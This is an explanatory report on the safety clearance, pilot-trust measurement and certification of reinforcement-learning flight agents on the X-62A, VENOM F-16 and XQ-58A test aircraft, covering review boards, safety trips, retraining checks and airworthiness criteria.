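At Edwards, the team writes a test plan and a safety plan, which lists the hazards and the measures against each. Under the *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025), a technical review then checks the test plan. Next, a safety review board of independent specialists suggests improvements to the safety plan and rates the remaining risk. A commander decides whether to accept that risk, and the rating determines how senior the commander must be.

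| Risk level | Who approves the test |
|---|---|
| Low | Squadron commander |
| Medium | Group commander |
| High | Commander of the Air Force Test Center, who has delegated this to the wing commander |

The Test Pilot School's commandant counts as a group commander and can approve low- and medium-risk tests for the school's curriculum, which includes student projects such as Have Remy. Eglin, where the VENOM F-16s fly, follows the same parent instruction, but the U.S. Air Force moved approval of low-risk tests from the group commander to the squadron commander in its supplement for that base.

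The board considers both how bad a mishap would be and how likely it is. The ceiling for "negligible" risk, which qualifies for a shorter review, is $600, which is a mishap cost of $60,000 multiplied by a probability of 1 per cent. To qualify, a test that could destroy a $30 million jet would need a probability of loss below one in 50,000. No team could show that a new agent alone meets that standard, so any low rating has to depend mostly on the safeguards and the pilot.

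A board can rate test points separately, as the Society of Experimental Test Pilots' *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process* explains. For example, it could rate flights against simulated opponents as low risk and head-on passes as medium. If the team later wants to lower a rating, the commander responsible for the original risk level must agree, so the team cannot avoid a senior commander by downgrading its own test.

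Reviewers must have no personal stake in the test's success, and Demsher advises against using the main contractor's staff. But reviewers are allowed to have helped with the safety plan or to take part in the flights, and the Eglin supplement permits reviewers from within the test unit. These rules address incentives more than expertise. A board for a learned controller also needs someone who understands reinforcement learning, because a specialist in structures may not think to ask what the agent was rewarded for.

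The board rates the risk of harm once the safeguards have acted, so the "low risk" rating that Gray described to The Air Current is consistent with a higher risk that the agent flies badly. Another speaker in the DARPA video said that the jet's safety features had let the team take such "elevated technical risks".

### The safety pilot and "knock it off"

"Knock it off" is the radio call that ends a manoeuvre for every aircraft taking part. Anyone in the test can make the call, and the team agrees before the flight which events require it. For a dogfight, these would normally include losing sight of the other jet, breaking the minimum separation, a radio failure, low fuel and the arrival of an unexpected aircraft. When an agent is flying, they should also include any manoeuvre that nobody briefed. A safety trip only disconnects the agent in one jet and does not tell the other pilot to stop.

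An agent that receives only flight data can't respond to a radio call, so the safety pilot has to disconnect it. If the call takes a second and the pilot needs another second to react, two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover about 3,500 feet before the agent is disconnected. A call that starts when they are 2,000 feet apart on a collision course is too late. The team therefore has to plan head-on passes so that the jets miss each other even if nobody makes the call.

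The safety pilot's work begins before the agent takes over. In the formation test that Hobbs and colleagues planned, a human pilot flies the jet into and out of the test range, and the crew reports each phase to a ground station. The team plans every scenario in advance, runs it in simulation first, and leaves enough room for the safety pilot of either aircraft to recover. The safety pilot can also compare the flight with the simulation, and can disconnect the agent before it reaches any limit if, for example, the jet rolls right when the pilot expects a left turn.

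During the ACE flights, two pilots monitored the X-62A's systems and switched between agents, according to Defense News. Switching let them test more agents per flight, but the crew had to remember how each agent normally behaved, because a manoeuvre that was routine for one could be a warning sign in another.

### DARPA's campaign from December 2022 to September 2023

In December 2022, the X-62A flew with ACE agents developed by EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. DARPA reports that the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, from varied starting positions. The jet could not collide with a simulated opponent, so the team could study how the agents handled a real aircraft before adding that risk. The agents could still have overstressed the jet or flown it towards the ground.

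DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said using the X-62A let the team skip that stage and save a year or more. A small aircraft is cheap to replace, but it responds differently from an F-16, so an agent would have needed changes before moving to the full-size jet. Skipping the stage was reasonable because the X-62A already had a proven trip system and a pilot on board. A team without these safeguards would have lost its only chance to make mistakes on an inexpensive aircraft.

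In December, Hefron reported no major issues and said that the differences from simulation were to be expected. They could have been in the jet's motion, the timing of commands or the agents' tactics. The kind of difference matters because an agent that misjudges the jet's response can exceed a load limit, whereas misjudging an opponent loses it a simulated fight.

The satellite team published a more useful comparison. After the flight, they reran their ground tests from the satellite's actual starting conditions and plotted the results against the flight data. The satellite's orientation usually differed by less than 5 degrees between the tests and the flight, and the difference was largest while the satellite settled after a big turn. A fighter team could do the same after each flight, looking first at the moments just after a hard pull or roll.

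ACE flew a second series of tests in April 2023 and a third in September, when the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a crewed F-16. In the DARPA video that The War Zone quotes, Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, coming "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Some fights started with the agent at a disadvantage. Students at the school helped design the tests.

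That order gave people more time to react in the early flights. When the agent is defending, the human pilot behind it can see both aircraft and controls the closing speed. A pursuer flying 50 miles an hour faster takes about 27 seconds to close a 2,000-foot gap. When the agent is attacking, it controls the closing speed, and the pilot in front has a poorer view. In a head-on pass, the same gap closes in little more than a second.

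Another speaker in the video said that the agents broke none of the training rules that keep practice combat safe. Officials would not give the results of the fights. The published accounts also omit the closest distance in each type of set-up and the number of safety trips, which would be more useful to a safety reviewer than the results. DARPA continued the flights in 2024, according to its *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

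### Where the accounts disagree

Most accounts give a total of 21 flights, which almost certainly includes the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 missions before the dogfights began, but The War Zone counts 21 flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, and Defense News dates the tests to December, April and September, when the dogfights took place. AFRL counted 12 flights on the X-62A in December, including those with its own agents, so at least nine of the 21 came later.

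Accounts also differ on the jet's speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives it as Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, which is about 1,320 miles an hour even in the coldest air at high altitude. Most others give 1,200 miles an hour. Neither figure is plausible for one jet in a dogfight, because reversing direction in a 9 g turn would take about 19 seconds at 1,200 miles an hour, compared with 9 seconds at 550. Copp reported that the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing another jet in 2024. The officials probably meant that 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed of two jets flying towards each other at 600 each, and "Mach 2" looks like a rough conversion of the same number.

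The third disagreement matters most for safety. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the pilots did not have to use the safety switch "during the dogfights", which leaves open whether they had to use it earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights. Together, these accounts suggest that no pilot had to step in during the campaign.

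However, neither statement rules out automatic safety trips, which happen without anyone touching the switch. Gray's description of how a trip feels suggests the jet's pilots have experienced some, though not necessarily on these 21 flights. Pilots also routinely take control at the end of a test. So "never had to take over" is good evidence that the agents did not alarm the crew, but weaker evidence that they stayed within every limit.

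### Keeping a clearance after overnight retraining

ACE engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They changed more than 100,000 lines of code over the campaign, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The line count is a poor guide to how much the agents changed, because retraining alters a network's weights, which are stored as data, and can make an agent behave completely differently without any new code.

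The clearance can remain valid after such changes only if safety doesn't depend on a particular network, as with the X-62A's trips. This is easiest to achieve for a lone jet at high altitude. It is harder in a head-on pass, where the safeguards have about a second to act and safety depends more on the agent's actions. The same overnight change should therefore get more testing before a dogfight with a real aircraft than before a flight against a simulated opponent.

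The current Edwards rules, which date from after the ACE campaign, would allow for both major and minor changes to an agent. Demsher describes a major amendment as a change outside the scope of the approved safety plan, such as a new hazard or a new type of test, which needs another independent review. An unexpected event in flight can also require a major amendment. A minor change stays within the plan's scope. A commander can approve minor changes in advance, so that an independent safety officer only has to confirm that each one is minor and doesn't alter the risk level. Retraining an agent could reasonably count as minor if its inputs, commands, limits and manoeuvres stayed the same, but not if it began to use a new sensor.

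Engineers do not yet have an agreed set of checks for a retrained agent. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues expect satellite operators to retrain networks on the ground and send up periodic updates, but write that concrete steps for verifying them "are not yet established". For a fighter, sensible regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work, would include these:

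| Test of the new agent | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the file on the jet is the one the team tested | A wrong or damaged network |
| Run it on the flight computer, connected to a simulator | Late commands or mismatched units |
| Fly the old and new agents through the same simulated fights | Smaller margins |
| Repeat every scenario in which an earlier agent failed | The return of an old fault |
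| Measure how fast it approaches each limit | Trips that would now act too late |
| Fly a few gentle manoeuvres before resuming the test | Differences that the simulator does not reproduce |

Many of these tests, but not all, can be finished in one night. Suppose each simulated fight lasts two minutes. In ten hours, ten ordinary computers running in real time could complete 3,000 fights, while a single rig with the real flight hardware could complete only 300. Even if all 300 passed without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the 3/N rule given earlier. The team should therefore save the rig for the hardest cases and run the rest in software.

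Counting violations is also a weak way to compare two agents. If the old agent causes no trips in 300 fights and the new one causes three, that is only weak evidence that the new one is less safe, because if they were equally safe, all three trips would fall to the new one by chance one time in eight. Comparing the worst margin in each pair of matching fights uses all 300 results, so it can reveal a decline before the new agent breaks any limit.

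Hefron and Col. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said that the team sometimes loaded software after takeoff. That is defensible if the crew is only choosing among agents that have already passed their ground tests. It would be much harder to justify if engineers had retrained the agent during the flight, and it is unclear from the published accounts which the team did.

### Real sensors in 2026

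In the ACE dogfights, the agents received their opponent's position directly. Search noted in May 2025 that the X-62A still did not use real-world sensors. That changed in April 2026, when agents in a project called HAVE HEAT steered the jet using an infrared sensor in a pod. The target was a T-38 jet trainer, according to AVweb. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the agents carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force announced the results in August.

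A sensor adds new ways for an agent to go wrong. An infrared sensor detects heat, which gives the direction of a target but not its distance, so software has to estimate the distance. Suppose the software puts the T-38 at 3 kilometres when it is at 2, and the gap is closing at 100 metres a second. The jets would then meet in 20 seconds instead of the estimated 30. The crew needs another way to measure the distance, because a safeguard that relied on the same estimate would have the same error.

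The published accounts do not include the closest distance between the jets or the number of failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 27 intercepts. The intercepts do show that the team could connect a real sensor to an agent and repeat the result over several flights. Kohler reports that engineers completed all the ground testing for HAVE HEAT and a parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, within three months. That is fast for new equipment on a fighter, but far slower than an overnight software update.

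### From one special jet to a fleet

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how many agents can fly. The VENOM programme is meant to remove that limit by fitting a kit to standard F-16s. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, reports that the first modified jet flew two years after work on the aircraft began. Flights in June 2026 checked that the aircraft worked properly with the new equipment, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. About a month later, an agent flew the aircraft while a pilot monitored from the cockpit.

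Separating these steps makes faults easier to trace. No agent was flying in June, so if the jet had behaved oddly, engineers could have blamed the kit. If they had tried the kit and the agent together, they would have had to work out which was responsible.

The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and DARPA says a pilot can move between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". Because the core software is unchanged, decades of evidence about how the F-16 flies still apply. That evidence doesn't cover the kit itself, or commands that a human pilot would never give.

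The team also has to test the switch in hard manoeuvres as well as in level flight. If the agent is holding a 4 g turn and the pilot's stick is centred, switching to the pilot could suddenly reduce the command to about 1 g, and the load on the crew would drop just as the pilot was taking over. The switch also has to work when the agent has stopped responding, since that is when the pilot will most need it.

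Evidence from the X-62A applies only partly to the VENOM jets. They are also F-16s, but an agent's commands take a different route to their control surfaces, with different delays and safeguards, so the team has to repeat the hardware tests and the first gentle flights. Once an agent has flown on one VENOM jet, the others should need fewer checks, mainly to confirm that their sensors and controls respond the same way.

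Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, published in September 2026, describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use the VENOM jets for combat at longer range and with several aircraft at once. Longer range gives crews more time to react, but more aircraft create more possible collisions, because four jets form six pairs that have to stay apart, compared with one pair for two jets. A team that has cleared an agent to fly with one other aircraft will have to build up again from wide spacing and simple manoeuvres before flying with more.

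### First flights without a crew

The XQ-58A first flew under learned control in July 2023, between ACE's second and third series of tests. The X-62A's safety pilot could feel a bad manoeuvre begin and take over from the cockpit, but the XQ-58A's remote pilot had to rely on a display and a data link, and waited for an automatic manoeuvre to level the aircraft before taking control. Before an agent first flies an uncrewed jet, the team therefore has to show that the display is correct, that the automatic recovery works and that the aircraft stays safe if the link fails. The X-62A's onboard pilot could cover for some of these failures.

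An uncrewed jet has advantages too, because a hard pull can't injure a pilot and the team can accept some chance of losing the aircraft over an empty range. Boards that multiply cost by probability also tend to rate a cheaper aircraft as a lower risk. If a drone costs a tenth as much as a fighter, it can be ten times as likely to crash for the same expected loss.

That calculation leaves out the XQ-58A's crewed chase aircraft. If the agent had turned suddenly towards it, its crew would have been at risk and would have had no switch to disconnect the agent. A board should rate such a test as a flight near a crewed jet, even though nobody is aboard the agent's aircraft.

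## Measuring whether pilots' trust is justified

After a commander clears an agent to fly, the pilot on board must still decide how closely to watch it and when to take over. Those decisions depend on trust, which is the pilot's feeling about the agent and shows in how much the pilot relies on it. Trustworthiness is how well the agent performs. Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, so that the pilot relies on the agent where it performs well and takes over where it doesn't.

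*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes how to detect a mismatch between a pilot's trust and an agent's ability by comparing three probabilities. P_auto is the agent's real chance of completing a task, P_trust is the pilot's estimate of that chance, and P_man is the pilot's own chance of completing it by hand.

Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

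Suppose a pilot can fly a certain attack within limits 95 times in 100. If the agent manages 90 but the pilot believes it manages 99, the pilot will let the agent fly even though it is more likely to exceed the limits. If the agent manages 98 but the pilot believes it manages 90, the pilot will take over and do worse than the agent would have.

This comparison covers only the choice of who should fly. If the agent succeeds in 96 of 100 attempts and the pilot believes it succeeds in 99, leaving it in control is still right, so the comparison doesn't detect the over-trust. But the pilot expects one failure in 100 attempts when the actual rate is four, and may look away for too long. A safety pilot needs a more accurate estimate than someone who only chooses who flies.

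Over-trust is dangerous in a fighter because a pilot who takes over late may have too little height or distance to recover. Under-trust can also be fatal. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a military aviation slide set, discusses a UH-60M Black Hawk crash that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen, and includes the question of why there was a reluctance to use automation. A pilot who distrusts an AI agent may also disconnect it in the middle of a sound manoeuvre and have to take over in a hard turn at low altitude.

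### Trust measurements in the ACE programme

DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution* lists four aims for the programme's work on trust: to measure, calibrate, increase and predict it. Increasing trust conflicts with calibrating it when a pilot trusts an agent too much. Taylor acknowledges that a cockpit display must sometimes reduce the pilot's trust in the system.

The measurements began before any ACE agent had flown a fighter. In Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, Col. Dan Javorsek, then the programme's manager, described flights in a two-seat L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out an AI's control inputs, so that to the test pilot in the back, the AI appeared to be flying. Cockpit sensors recorded the test pilot's physical responses. Researchers also tracked where the pilot's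 head and eyes were pointing, and compared the time spent looking outside to check on the AI with the time spent on a wider battle-management task.

The programme's main measure was time per disengagement, modelled on the miles per disengagement that developers of self-driving cars report. It is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a long time between disengagements may mean that the agent is flying well or that the pilot has stopped checking.

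A short interval is also ambiguous. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. The test pilot sometimes took over during taxiing out of impatience, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a person would, although the engineers considered it to be working as designed. Counting these takeovers as distrust would make the software look less reliable than it was.

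In early 2023 the Air Force Test Pilot School held a simulator event called the ACE Trust Capstone. The school's director of research, Malcolm Cotting, said the event gauged how well pilots and agents were aligned, and that trust-calibration flights in the X-62A would follow later that year, according to Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence progresses from F-16 virtual dogfights to real flight*. The school does not appear to have published the event's results or number of participants.

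More is public about a live-flight experiment that the school funded. Nine evaluation pilots took part. In each of nine dogfight scenarios, the pilot carried out a mission-management task while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers recorded disengagements, eye movements and mental workload in real time, and used conventional trust ratings to check that these measures could indicate trust. They left it to later work to establish whether the pilots had trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount.

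Judging whether pilots' trust is justified would require measuring the agent's reliability in the same scenarios as their trust. It is reasonable for pilots to check the agent half as often in one scenario as in another if it comes close to the aircraft's limits less often in the first. If it comes close equally often in both, the pilots are probably checking too little in the first or too much in the second.

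Other researchers have tried to change pilots' trust as well as measure it. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring an agent and doing other combat tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the agents' control of it was simulated. With the system on, the pilots performed better on their tasks, reported less workload and trusted the agents more. Higher trust, however, is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

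Taylor's company, SoarTech, took a different approach in its work for ACE, which Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes. It built a virtual-reality cockpit with a head-mounted display that gave pilots three cues about the agent:

- whether the agent judged its position to be offensive, neutral or defensive
- its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds
- the direction and strength of its next manoeuvre, with a spoken warning before high g.

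Taylor reports that pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably. The manoeuvre warning wasn't fully working when the pilots evaluated the display. This warning could matter most to a safety pilot, who has to brace for turns they didn't choose. Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where pilots feel the g-forces.

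### How pilots came to accept automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best long-run evidence on fighter pilots and automation comes from Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive when the pilot does not. Engineers were developing it by 1983, and according to ASASI it met "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. Their acceptance mattered because they can switch the system off.

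Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards about what had shaped their trust in the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots became much more accepting once the developers had dealt with their concern about false alarms.

The developers had begun by finding out what pilots considered a false alarm. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The team used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding an automatic recovery as premature and the last moment at which the hardest available pull-up would still clear the ground.

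Time works better than height above the ground, which earlier designers had used. With a hypothetical budget of 1.5 seconds, a jet flying at 250 metres a second would lose about 190 metres in that time in a 30-degree dive, but only about 33 in a 5-degree descent. A fixed buffer of 190 metres would make the system act at the right moment in the steep dive but about seven seconds too early in the shallow descent, a fault that pilots who fly low would meet constantly.

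The test pilots also valued the system's reliability, which they had experienced in tests. They liked that two arrows on the head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so the takeover doesn't surprise them, and that the system flies the same recovery that pilots train to fly.

Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers' perspective and credit the system's success partly to a close alignment between the engineering and test-pilot cultures. The pilots' resistance was useful in this case, because the premature recoveries they complained about were a real fault, and fixing it made the system better as well as more popular.

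The 15 test pilots interviewed knew the system unusually well, so their answers can't establish how the wider fighter force felt. A separate survey covered 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, but only about 12 per cent had experienced an activation. Most of those surveyed must have based their opinions on training, other pilots' accounts and the system's reputation. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves and name the system's visibility as one of the things that built trust.

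Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrows could encourage this, because they show a pilot how much closer to the ground the jet can go. The system's estimated 98 per cent effectiveness is based on the assumption that pilots fly as they did before they had it.

These findings only partly apply to agents. Auto GCAS has one task and one manoeuvre, so a pilot can learn in a few flights what it will do. It also provides convincing evidence of its value whenever it saves a pilot from a fatal dive. A dogfighting agent chooses among many manoeuvres, its developers may retrain it overnight, and even a perfect flight doesn't give its pilot such memorable evidence.

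### The Secretary's flight and the general's warning

Frank Kendall's flight in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 was a public demonstration of trust. Hatch and Kozaitis (2024) report in the Air Force's own account, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*, that the agents responded to a simulated threat during test points that formed parts of a dogfight. Copp, reporting for the Associated Press, described the jet as pursuing a nearby crewed aircraft. These accounts leave it unclear whether the flight carried any risk of hitting another aircraft.

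The Air Force's statement that nobody touched the controls probably refers only to the test points, and not to take-off and landing.

Kendall's flight adds almost no evidence of safety. Suppose the 21 flights of the ACE campaign had been independent trials of a single unchanging agent, and no pilot had needed to take over. The true share of flights needing a takeover could still have been as high as 13.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One more clean flight lowers that to 12.7 per cent. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because the agents kept changing. Although the agent would have flown the same way with anyone in the front seat, Kendall's willingness to fly shows that senior officials trusted the whole arrangement of agent, safety trips and safety pilot, and it may have influenced other people's trust.

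Gen. Mark Kelly, who had recently retired as head of Air Combat Command, set a more demanding condition for the uncrewed jets that the Air Force plans to fly alongside its fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he believes fighter pilots must be completely satisfied that the jets are safe to fly with before the service buys thousands of them, or the pilots will resist. The history of Auto GCAS supports his prediction about resistance. It also suggests that an official's ride won't satisfy pilots, since the test pilots' trust came largely from seeing the system work for themselves. But pilots' satisfaction is only a condition for using the aircraft, because they can be satisfied that it is safe when it isn't.

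### Whether staged clearance earns confidence

Hefron, the ACE manager, told reporters that safe operation had been the key to pilots' confidence in the AI. The build-up from simulation to head-on passes gives pilots good reasons for confidence, as long as they don't assume that results from one stage will hold in the next. A hundred uneventful runs against a simulated opponent are evidence of how the agent handles the jet, but provide little evidence of how close it will fly to a real opponent.

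Some evidence suggests that pilots make such distinctions. Wang and colleagues had two test pilots and three engineers review recordings from about 200 hours of tests and rate their trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust rose slowly during uneventful cruising, where the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. But at take-off and landing, the crew demanded more before they would leave the software in control, and the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch. The crew did not assume that software that flew well in cruise would also land well. The study is small, though, and the participants rated their trust afterwards, when they knew that the flights had ended well.

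Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes research on whether one unreliable drone lowers a pilot's trust in the whole group. Experienced fighter pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. This is encouraging for X-62A crews, who switch between agents in flight. It helps less when an agent has changed since its last flight, because the pilot's experience was with a different network.

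Unfamiliar manoeuvres are a harder test, because they can be within every limit and still look, from the cockpit, like the beginning of a failure. Wu, the fighter pilot on the Have Remy project, told Aerospace America that the agents sometimes did things a fighter pilot wouldn't recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile. One was the negative-g turn described earlier, on a flight that the engineer on board called "extremely nauseating".

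Suppose an agent makes 100 odd manoeuvres and two of them are real faults. A pilot could reasonably disconnect the agent every time, but would be right only twice and would ruin 98 test runs. After watching dozens of these manoeuvres end harmlessly, a pilot will reasonably learn to wait, and will then respond late to the two real faults.

Knowing that a manoeuvre is safe may not make a pilot comfortable with it. The pilots in Wang and colleagues' study distrusted any sudden nose-down movement just after take-off, even when it was safe. In tests that deliberately rocked the aircraft, they accepted larger and faster motions when flying by hand than when the software was flying, although they knew the software had finer control.

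Rehearsal helps with manoeuvres that the team can predict. The Have Remy students first watched their agents fly in a simulator cockpit to learn what was normal for each one. A team could also check the safety pilot's confidence by asking, before each run, how likely the agent is to stay within its limits. If the pilot gives 50 runs a 95 per cent chance each, the agent should stay within its limits in about 47 or 48. If it does so in only 40, the pilot is overconfident, and the team has learned this without an accident. The predictions should be separate for each kind of manoeuvre, because overconfidence in head-on passes could otherwise cancel out excessive caution in gentle turns.

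### Whether the safety pilot can react in time

A reliable agent is harder to supervise, because long periods without a fault give the supervisor little reason to keep checking. The nearest evidence comes from cars. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people in three groups for four weeks as they drove cars that could centre themselves in their lanes. In the last two weeks, the drivers were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel when using the system than when driving manually, although the pattern differed between the groups.

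Unlike these drivers, test pilots fly short runs, have rehearsed each one, and have watching the agent as their main job. These differences protect them less as flights with agents become routine, and less still under the arrangement ACE was working towards, in which the pilot manages a battle while the agent flies. In the 30-degree dive from earlier examples, the aircraft would lose about 625 metres of height while the pilot looked away for five seconds.

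Even an attentive pilot can't stop the fastest failures. The table uses the three rates of rise from the earlier comparison of safety trips and assumes the jet starts in a 4 g turn.

| Rate of rise | Time to the 6.8 g trip | Time to the 9 g structural limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g per second | 5.6 s | 10 s |
| 5 g per second | 0.56 s | 1.0 s |
| 12 g per second | 0.23 s | 0.42 s |

People need about a fifth of a second to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. A safety pilot also has to notice that the manoeuvre is wrong and decide to stop it. If that takes one second in all, the pilot can easily stop the slowest pull, would disconnect the agent at 9 g in the second case, and would be far too late in the third. Automatic trips therefore have to handle fast overloads. The pilot is more useful against slower problems that the trips don't monitor, such as an agent that breaks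 a briefed rule or drifts towards another aircraft.

Measured takeover times would show where the boundary lies, but the published accounts of the X-62A and VENOM flights don't include any. The ACE dogfights produced no such data because the pilots never had to take over. The study of drivers measured distraction, but not how long drivers needed to regain control.

A test team could measure takeover times by having a script introduce a fault when the safety pilot doesn't expect one, at a safe altitude and with the trips active. The faults should be rare and come late in long, uneventful runs, since a pilot who expects one every few minutes will be unusually alert. The slowest responses matter more than the average. Even if a pilot responded within 1.5 seconds in all 20 trials, up to 14 per cent of that pilot's responses could still be slower, at 95 per cent confidence.

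## Judging the evidence for airworthiness and certification

A safety pilot can have good reason to trust an agent on a test flight before anyone has approved it for service. The X-62A, the XQ-58A and the VENOM F-16s fly their agents under test clearances. Before the Air Force could give a learned controller to its squadrons, its engineering authorities would also have to find the design airworthy. To sell a civil aircraft with such a controller, a company would need a type certificate from a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

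| Permission | What it covers | What safety can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Test clearance | Named tests by a specialist crew in reserved airspace | Safety trips, a safety pilot and an empty range |
| Military airworthiness approval | A design flown by ordinary squadrons throughout its approved envelope | Evidence that the design meets the service's criteria |
| Civil type certification | A design that many operators can fly over populated areas | Evidence that the design meets the regulator's rules |

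A low-risk rating for a test is weak evidence for either of the other permissions, because the rating depends on a crew and a test range that ordinary service doesn't provide. In April 2024, seven months after the ACE dogfights, the Test Pilot School's commandant, Col. James Valpiani, said that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

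Civil regulators and standards committees have published much since then, but none of it yet gives manufacturers a settled way to certify a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, still recommends developing new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

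### Why software assurance fits a neural network badly

Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a standard under which they show that the software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They do this partly by tracing code to requirements. If a requirement limits the commanded load factor to 9 g, a reviewer can find the line that compares the command with 9 and the test that checks it.

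They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that this helps to show that the software has no unintended functions. If no test reaches a certain branch, either the tests are incomplete or the branch does something nobody asked for.

A reviewer learns little about a neural network by measuring code coverage or tracing code to requirements. The code that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so testing one flight condition out of millions can exercise every line and give 100 per cent coverage. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and a reviewer can't connect a weight of 0.37 to a requirement about load factor or anything else.

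Counting each neuron as a branch would create too many combinations to test. The agent that came second in the AlphaDogfight Trials used networks with 12,288 hidden neurons. If each neuron could only be on or off, there would be about 10^3,699 combinations. Many of them could never occur, but engineers could test only a tiny fraction of the rest.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes the same problem. Designers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones, but with a trained network the most detailed description available is the network itself. The FAA also points out that engineers may be unable to list the ways a network can misbehave, which a standard failure analysis requires.

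Conventional methods still work for the software and hardware that run the network. Engineers can verify that the flight computer loads the right weights, does the arithmetic correctly and finishes on time. They can then be confident that the aircraft is running the network exactly as trained, but they still don't know whether the network will command something dangerous.

### A safety filter and the military criteria

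Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, examined whether a safety filter could make up for this under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US Defense Department's handbook of airworthiness criteria. They argue that the handbook assumes reasoning of this form:

C and V, therefore S

C stands for the verified properties of the controller, V for those of the vehicle, and S for the safety of the aircraft. For a large network, nobody can complete C. With a filter, the reasoning becomes

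C′ and R and V′, therefore S

R stands for the verified properties of the filter. C′ and V′ are shorter lists of properties for the controller and the vehicle, which should be easier to verify because the filter now does much to keep the aircraft within its limits.

The team reviewed the criteria relevant to autonomous control in sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computers and software). They judged that developers could meet most of them with methods the handbook already lists, but that two needed a different kind of argument.

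| Criterion | Difficulty with a network | What a filter can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3: evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events | Nobody can check every command the network might give | Meets the criterion only for hazards that the filter's limits prevent |
| 15.2.3: plan how to verify every function of the integrated system | Complete verification of the network is impractical | Can meet the criterion in full, if the evidence about the filter is sound |

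A filter that enforces an altitude floor and a geofence supports compliance with criterion 14.3.3 for the hazards of hitting the ground and leaving the test range, but not for hazards that those limits don't cover, such as rapid commands that wear out the actuators.

An assurance argument replaces direct verification. It is a tree of claims, with evidence supporting each branch. The top claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network gives an unsafe command. The claims below it are that every command passes through the filter, that the filter lets through only commands that respect the limits, and that a safe command will still exist at the next step. The lowest level covers details, including whether the model of the aircraft is good enough and how closely the real aircraft follows its commands.

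The full argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Mathematical analysis is the largest category, with 11 items, while expert reviews account for six and simulation results for five. The list has no separate category for flight tests, though an authority would surely want some for an aircraft like the X-62A, whose load factor overshot its commanded limit in flight.

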